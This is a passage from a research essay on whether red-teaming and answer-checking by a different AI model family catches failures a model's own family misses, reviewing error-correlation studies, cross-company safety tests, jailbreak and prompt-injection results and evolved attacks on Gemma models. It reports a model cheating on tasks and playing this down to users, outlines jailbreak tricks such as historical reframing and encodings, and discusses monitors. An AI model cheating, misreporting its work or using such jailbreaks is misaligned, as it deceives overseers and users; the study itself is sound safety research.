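| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, cuts it to 6.3%. In practice, a more accurate checker might also have more correlated errors, as the studies of leading models suggest. But in this example the correlation would have to rise above about 0.51 before the more accurate checker did worse than the less correlated one.

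The correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured averaged 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, and counted a joint error when both models accepted the same false claim. They judged whether a model accepted a claim with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its written answer.

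Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the joint error. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the reason was an imbalance in the sample. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. Because they could appear only in cross-family pairs, they made those pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues removed them, the joint error fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and stayed at 8.4% with the second. When they compared only models of similar size, even the drop in correlation was no longer statistically clear.

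Individual pairs varied much more than these averages, with joint errors from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore do better to measure the overlap between the models they are considering than to rely on which families the models come from.

The family comparison used probes, so it may not apply exactly to written answers. Gorbett and colleagues found, though, that errors in the models' yes-or-no outputs were about as correlated as errors from the first type of probe (0.25 and 0.28). They also used a fixed set of claims, so the study can't show what a tester would find by actively searching for failures.

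A checker with a low joint error may still raise too many false alarms to be useful. The averages from Hossain and colleagues illustrate this. Suppose a leading model is wrong 8% of the time. A second leading model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56 would share about 59% of its mistakes. A small open model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would share only about 45%. The small model is the better checker by that measure, but it would disagree with the leading model on about 35% of cases, and the leading model would be wrong in only about one in eight of those. The two leading models would disagree on about 6% of cases, and each would be wrong in half of those.

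The small model could still be worth using if a person or an automatic test can easily settle each disagreement. If every disagreement needs an expert, the other leading model might find more mistakes for the same effort.

### Checking answers across families

The best evidence in favour of outside checkers comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model attempted each problem, then either the same model or a different one judged whether the answer was correct.

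The benefit of checking is measured as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right. The checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 18 of the 40 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct and the benefit is 15 percentage points. If the checker accepted the same 54 correct answers but only 12 wrong ones, the benefit would be about 22 points. Accepting fewer wrong answers is therefore an important way for a checker to improve.

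On average, checking helped most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Across families, checking also helped less when the checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking.

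These results don't isolate the effect of shared ancestry. A strong model's partners from other families were often weaker, which left more mistakes for it to find and probably made some of them easier to spot. In part of the study, Lu and colleagues also counted the original and further-trained versions of a model as different families. The DeepSeek-R1 models they used are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on its own model's output, so some of the "cross-family" pairs shared a lineage. Those pairs might have made the advantage of an unrelated checker look smaller than it is.

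Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions. A model can often verify a mathematical or logical answer without having to find it, but a checker that doesn't know a fact has little else to go on.

These results may differ from those of Gorbett and colleagues because the tasks were different. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same claims separately, so neither saw the other's reasoning. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a model checking its own work saw a solution built on its own habits of reasoning and tended to accept it. An outside checker avoids that bias even if it knows no more about the subject.

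Models favor familiar answers even when another model wrote them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions right (51% against 41%).

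A judge can show this favouritism without recognising its own style. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that marked an answer as correct whenever it matched their own. These judges accepted every mistake they shared, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They also underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Using a judge from another family reduces the overrating only if that judge makes different mistakes from the model it is judging, and it doesn't stop the underrating.

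### Why separate families might share mistakes

Most developers train their models on large amounts of text from the web, so the same false statements and gaps probably appear in the training data of many families. This is a plausible cause of shared errors, but it is hard to test because developers rarely publish their data. The evidence suggests that network design isn't the main cause. Goel and colleagues found that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, may not reduce the similarity much. In Go, too, a transformer shared the weakness first found in convolutional programs.

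Training on other models' output could also spread mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, to avoid pairs in which one model descended directly from the other. But one developer may still have trained on text from the other's model, or both may have used text from a third developer's model. None of these studies measured how much such training contributes to shared mistakes.

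After a model has learned from general text, developers usually train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The evidence on whether this later training makes models' mistakes more alike is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues applied one form of this training to three small models, the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This makes it less likely that the method itself causes the strong correlations among leading models, though the experiment was tiny compared with what large companies do. It also couldn't show the effect of companies using similar examples or paying people to apply similar standards.

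Similar standards could explain another of their results. On 300 pairs of responses labelled for safety, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the reference labels only 71% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so they often agreed with one another against the labels. The models may have learned the same mistaken idea of what is safe, or they may share a reasonable standard that differs from the labellers'.

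One known way for models to share traits does depend on ancestry. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences with no apparent connection to owls. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out suspicious numbers. The effect generally disappeared when the two had different base models.

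A developer that trains new models on the output of its older ones could therefore pass on a flaw that nobody can see in the training data. A checker built on a different base model should be much less likely to pick up the flaw this way, even if it trains on the same text. But it can still learn false statements or bad arguments that appear openly in the text.

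## Does red-teaming by a different model family find what a family misses in itself?

Outside testers have found failures in language models that heavy in-house testing missed. In the best-documented cases, though, the outside teams also differed in staff, methods and access, so it is unclear how much a different model family contributed. The studies of shared errors can't settle this either, because the models in them answered fixed sets of questions, whereas a red-teamer has to search for situations nobody has thought to test.

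### Eliciting a failure and recognising it

Red-teaming has two steps. The tester first gets the system into a situation that it handles badly. Someone then has to recognise the result as a failure.

In Go, the rules take care of the second step, so KataGo's adversary could learn the ring attack even if it misjudged rings itself.

A few language model failures are just as clear-cut, such as revealing a secret PIN, which a short program can detect. But a person or another model usually has to judge whether a reply gives dangerous help, or whether an agent's account of its own work is misleading. A judging model that shares the target's blind spot will rate the failure as good behaviour.

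Simple programs can misjudge results too. In an example from *GPT-Red*, the target had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacking model asked it to reply in Chinese, which the checking program would count as a violation, so the attack exposed a fault in the test rather than in the model. OpenAI notes that its attackers often exploit ambiguities like this one.

Recognising cheating can change a test result enormously. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half of the time. The model sometimes cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider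 any of the three a reliable measurement.

A different model family could therefore help by trying attacks that models in the target's own family wouldn't try, or by recognising failures that they would overlook. A model might help in one of these ways but not the other.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they wanted to understand problems their own tests might have missed. Both companies relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards.

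OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | As well as o3 or slightly better |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Less well than o3 and o4-mini, partly because of grading errors |
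| Not making up facts | Refused up to 70% of questions, and were often wrong when they did answer |
| Not scheming, such as by deceiving people | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without |

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any model it tested. In these tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially in their willingness to help with harmful requests.

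OpenAI learned little about new kinds of failure from these results. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It singled out some of Anthropic's scenarios as novel, including tests of whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and spirituality and gratitude. Anthropic's staff could have chosen these scenarios whichever model they used to run the tests.

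The jailbreak results show that a model's weaknesses don't depend only on which company built it. The Claude models were most vulnerable to a trick that turns a harmful request into a question about history, such as asking which tactics for promoting racism were most effective in the past. OpenAI's o3 usually resisted this trick, though encoded requests sometimes worked on it. The historical trick worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on o3. Whether a model reasoned before answering may have mattered more than who built it. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks.

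Another test shows how an attack's success can depend on which model it was developed against. OpenAI's human red-teamers had found conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. OpenAI replayed these conversations to the Claude models, which resisted them even better than o3 did. OpenAI had expected this, since the attacks targeted its own models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude would resist people who had spent the same time attacking Claude.

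Recognizing real flaws was also difficult. On a set of 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 variations, Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord who despised several groups of people asked what to tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's reply, which listed lawful criteria to apply equally to everyone.

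These mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude. Perhaps the grader was better suited to the way OpenAI's models refuse, although OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation. If so, an outside judge may flag acceptable behaviour as a flaw because it is unfamiliar.

Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models can't isolate the effect of model family. When Anthropic tested a GPT model, the staff, test suite and incentives differed from those in OpenAI's own tests of that model. Each company also knew its own models better and had more access to them, which is one reason OpenAI warned against exact comparisons. In OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models, many attacks came from people or fixed collections of prompts, so the exercise was mostly one company testing another's models rather than one model attacking another.

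Such exercises depend on competitors cooperating. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month the results appeared, after OpenAI allegedly broke its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

A second round could be more informative if the companies kept the tests the same and changed only the attacking model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source tool for this kind of testing, Petri, which was released after the 2025 exercise and uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Researchers could run such a tool with a Claude model as the agent, then repeat the run with a GPT model.

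### What outsiders found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, its in-house attacker, so outside tests of GPT-5.6 can show what a large in-house effort missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, also describes a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many forbidden requests without changes for each one.

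The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computation on an A100 graphics processor. OpenAI measured each jailbreak by how many tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, an attacker could complete with it despite all the safeguards. An attacker using the best jailbreak from the search could complete 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

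The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, then tested the safeguards over several rounds. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

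This is strong evidence that outsiders can elicit failures after an extensive in-house search, but not that they need a different model family to do it. UK AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and learn immediately how the safeguards had classified each message. Real attackers have none of this information. The testers' own skill may also have mattered more than any model they used.

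Four private organisations also tested the safeguards, using both human experts and automated methods. Many of their testers had worked on earlier OpenAI models and had built up knowledge and techniques, which OpenAI considers an advantage. KataGo's adversary similarly learned from many games against its target, though the human testers' knowledge covered a series of related models.

Prompt injection allows a more direct comparison between in-house and outside results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's success rates for attacks hidden in material that a model reads while working. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which has results for the same models on another benchmark.

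| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test: average success rate of attacks | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Anthropic's figures: success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. OpenAI's figures give no sign that Luna, the smallest and cheapest of the three, is easier to attack than Sol, but in Anthropic's figures, attackers succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol.

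The tests also gave different results on whether newer models resist attacks better. OpenAI found that each new model resisted GPT-Red better than the last. But according to Anthropic, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts almost as often as against its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.0% and 20.8%).

OpenAI's training may have taught its models to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks in general, much as KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it trained against and then lost to new ones. But the tests also differed in their scenarios and probably in their settings, and Anthropic is a competitor that reported its own model did best. The two companies nearly agree on the chance that a single attack succeeds against Sol, which Anthropic puts at 3.1%.

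Another important test used human-written attacks from a public prompt-injection competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran in 2025 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that OpenAI took from the competition's dataset. The attacks came from outsiders, but nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6, so the same people might still succeed if they could write new attacks for it.

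Outsiders continue to find failures in newer models. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the testing company Gray Swan reports that a single jailbreak attempt got GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons 1.4% of the time and with biological weapons 2.9% of the time. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public competition in November 2026, attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate among 24 models. These rates are low, but an attacker can try many times. The figures don't show which of these failures the developers had already found.

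UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets to see whether it would cheat. The model often played down its cheating or left it out of its messages to users, though it called the same strategy cheating in its private reasoning. In other tests, automatic monitors that could read the model's private reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only its actions. So what a judge can see may matter more for recognizing cheating than which model family the judge comes from.

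### Attacks on four generations of Gemma

The proposal to red-team with another model family assumes that related models share blind spots. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested whether attacks on one generation of Google's open Gemma models also work on the others.

The attacker, an evolutionary algorithm, began with 400 harmful requests and combined them with strategies such as role-play and encodings such as Base64, which turns text into a different set of characters. It repeatedly altered these attacks and kept the most successful one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran it three times against each of the four model generations, then replayed the attacks it kept against the other three generations. A small Llama model judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if the target neither refused nor gave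 a harmless answer.

| Target | Original requests | Attacks evolved against this model | Attacks evolved against other generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | At most 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than its predecessor in all three runs, so newer models in a family aren't always safer. Mitra suggests that adding the ability to process images may have disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but can't rule out other causes.

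Attacks evolved against one generation seldom worked on another. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, they did worse than the original, unevolved requests. The comparison is rough because the evolved set had a different mix of harms and many encoded requests. Some decline was also inevitable, since the algorithm kept whatever happened to work on its own target. Even so, most of the attacks it found were specific to one model rather than effective across the family.

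The models may still share weaknesses, even though these particular attacks didn't carry over from one to another. Requests for help with cybercrime succeeded more often than any other type against each of the first three generations (70%, 47% and 83% of the time), but only 2% of the time against Gemma 4. Similarly, an adversary trained against one Go program won few games against others, although those programs also misjudged rings.

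The study also shows how much the results depend on correctly recognizing a successful attack. Its first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, replayed attacks worked on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 between 44% and 52% of the time, but most of the replies it counted were harmless. When Mitra also required harmful content, the apparent transfer between generations shrank by a factor of 6 to 16, leaving much less evidence of shared weaknesses.

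The corrected figures still depend on the judge. A larger Llama model checked 52 replies and agreed with 34 of the original judge's 46 verdicts of harm. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about refusals but only slightly better than chance about harm. Both came from the same family, so they may have shared mistakes that this check couldn't reveal.

### Changing only the attacker or the judge

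*RedEvoAgent* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it keeps the target and test set fixed while changing the attacking model. MiniMax-M2.5 first developed an "attack skill" against an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The skill is guidance about which attack tools to try and when to switch after a failure. Two small Qwen models then both attacked more successfully with the skill than without it.

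The skill also helped when the target changed from Claude Code to Codex, another program that lets a model work with files and other tools. Attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time with the skill and 80.8% without it. With a skill developed for Codex, they succeeded 92.8% of the time.

These results concern elicitation. They suggest that knowledge of how to attack can transfer between model families, so a developer might get some of the benefit of an outside attacker by giving that attacker's methods to an in-house model. They don't show which family makes the best attacker. The Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.5 probably differ in capability, and none of them belongs to the target's family.

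The closest test of recognition changed only what the judge believed about the author. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes whether Claude models rated transcripts differently when told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable preference for its own family. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

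That is reassuring about open favouritism, but it doesn't test for shared blind spots. A judge can ignore the author's name and still favour answers that resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues found.

### How far does the lesson from Go apply?

The Go experiments support testing by an opponent whose only goal is to make the target fail. An adversary with that goal exposed a flaw in KataGo that years of ordinary use had not. UK AISI's testers were also trying to break the system they tested, and they found jailbreaks that still worked after a very large in-house search.

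The evidence from Go provides little support for choosing an attacker by its model family. The adversary closely resembled KataGo in design and training, and programs from other teams shared KataGo's weakness.

But the model an attacker starts from could matter more for language models than it did in Go. KataGo's adversary started from random weights, whereas a language-model attacker inherits the tendencies of its starting model. A model from another family might soon try attacks that an in-house attacker almost never produces. This advantage is plausible, but the outside tests of GPT-5.6 don't measure it.

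Go provides no evidence on whether outside judges help, because the rules determine who wins. The evidence from language models is more encouraging for outside judges than for outside attackers. Lu and colleagues found that models were generally better at checking answers from other families than at checking their own. The benefit is limited because leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

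A developer can also try to make its safeguards fail independently without using another company's model. For biological risks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse harmful requests and trained the classifiers that watch its conversations separately, so that one mistake would be less likely to defeat both. Separate training may not remove mistakes that come from a shared policy or base model.

### An experiment that could decide the question

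Researchers could directly test whether using a different family helps by having two model families attack each other and themselves. They would choose a target and an attacker from each family and run all four pairings with the same instructions, number of attempts and computing budget. Both families should have public training histories, so that the researchers can check that neither learned from the other's output.

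More capable attackers generally succeed more often, so the two attackers should also be similarly skilled. General exam scores are only a rough guide to attacking skill, so the researchers could first test both attackers on a model from a third family and choose versions that do about equally well.

Running all four pairings also corrects for any remaining difference in strength. If s(X,Y) is the success rate of an attacker from family X against a target from family Y, the average advantage of attacking another family is

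[s(A,B) + s(B,A) − s(A,A) − s(B,B)] / 2

Suppose A's attacker succeeds 20% of the time against A's target, while B's attacker succeeds 40% of the time. Using an outside attacker seems to add 20 percentage points. But suppose that against B's target, A's attacker succeeds 30% of the time and B's attacker 46%. The formula then gives an outside advantage of only 2 points, because B's attacker is better against both targets.

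Success rates alone wouldn't show whether an outsider finds anything new, so the researchers should also count the failures that only one attacker finds. They should group these failures by underlying weakness, because two prompts can look different and exploit the same flaw. They would also need a second attacker from the target's own family as a comparison, since any additional search is likely to find something. If a second in-house attacker finds 12 new kinds of failure and an outside attacker finds 15, the difference in family accounts for at most three of the 15.

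The researchers should run the comparison twice, once with attackers that are only prompted, as in most current red-teaming, and once with attackers trained against a fixed copy of the target using equal computation. If the outsider's advantage disappeared after training, a developer with enough computing power could rely on its own models. If it remained or grew, the attacker's starting point would matter even after long training.

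To study recognition separately, researchers should have judges from both families and a third assess every reply without knowing which model wrote it or which attacker prompted it. Human experts should settle disagreements and examine a random sample of the replies that all the judges accepted, because a blind spot shared by every judge would produce no disagreement. Some tasks should have results that a program can check exactly, so that the researchers can measure how many failures the judges miss.

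Each comparison needs several independent runs. Mitra's three runs per model were too few, because even if two models were equally vulnerable, one model's three results would all be higher than the other's by chance in 2 of 20 cases, or 10%. With five runs per model, this would happen in 2 of 252 cases, or less than 1%.

A final stage could measure how useful the discovered failures are. The researchers would train one copy of the target on failures found by its own family and another on an equal number found by the outsider. They would then train new attackers, from a family not used earlier, against each copy. Comparing how well the two copies resisted would show which set of failures gave better protection against new attacks.
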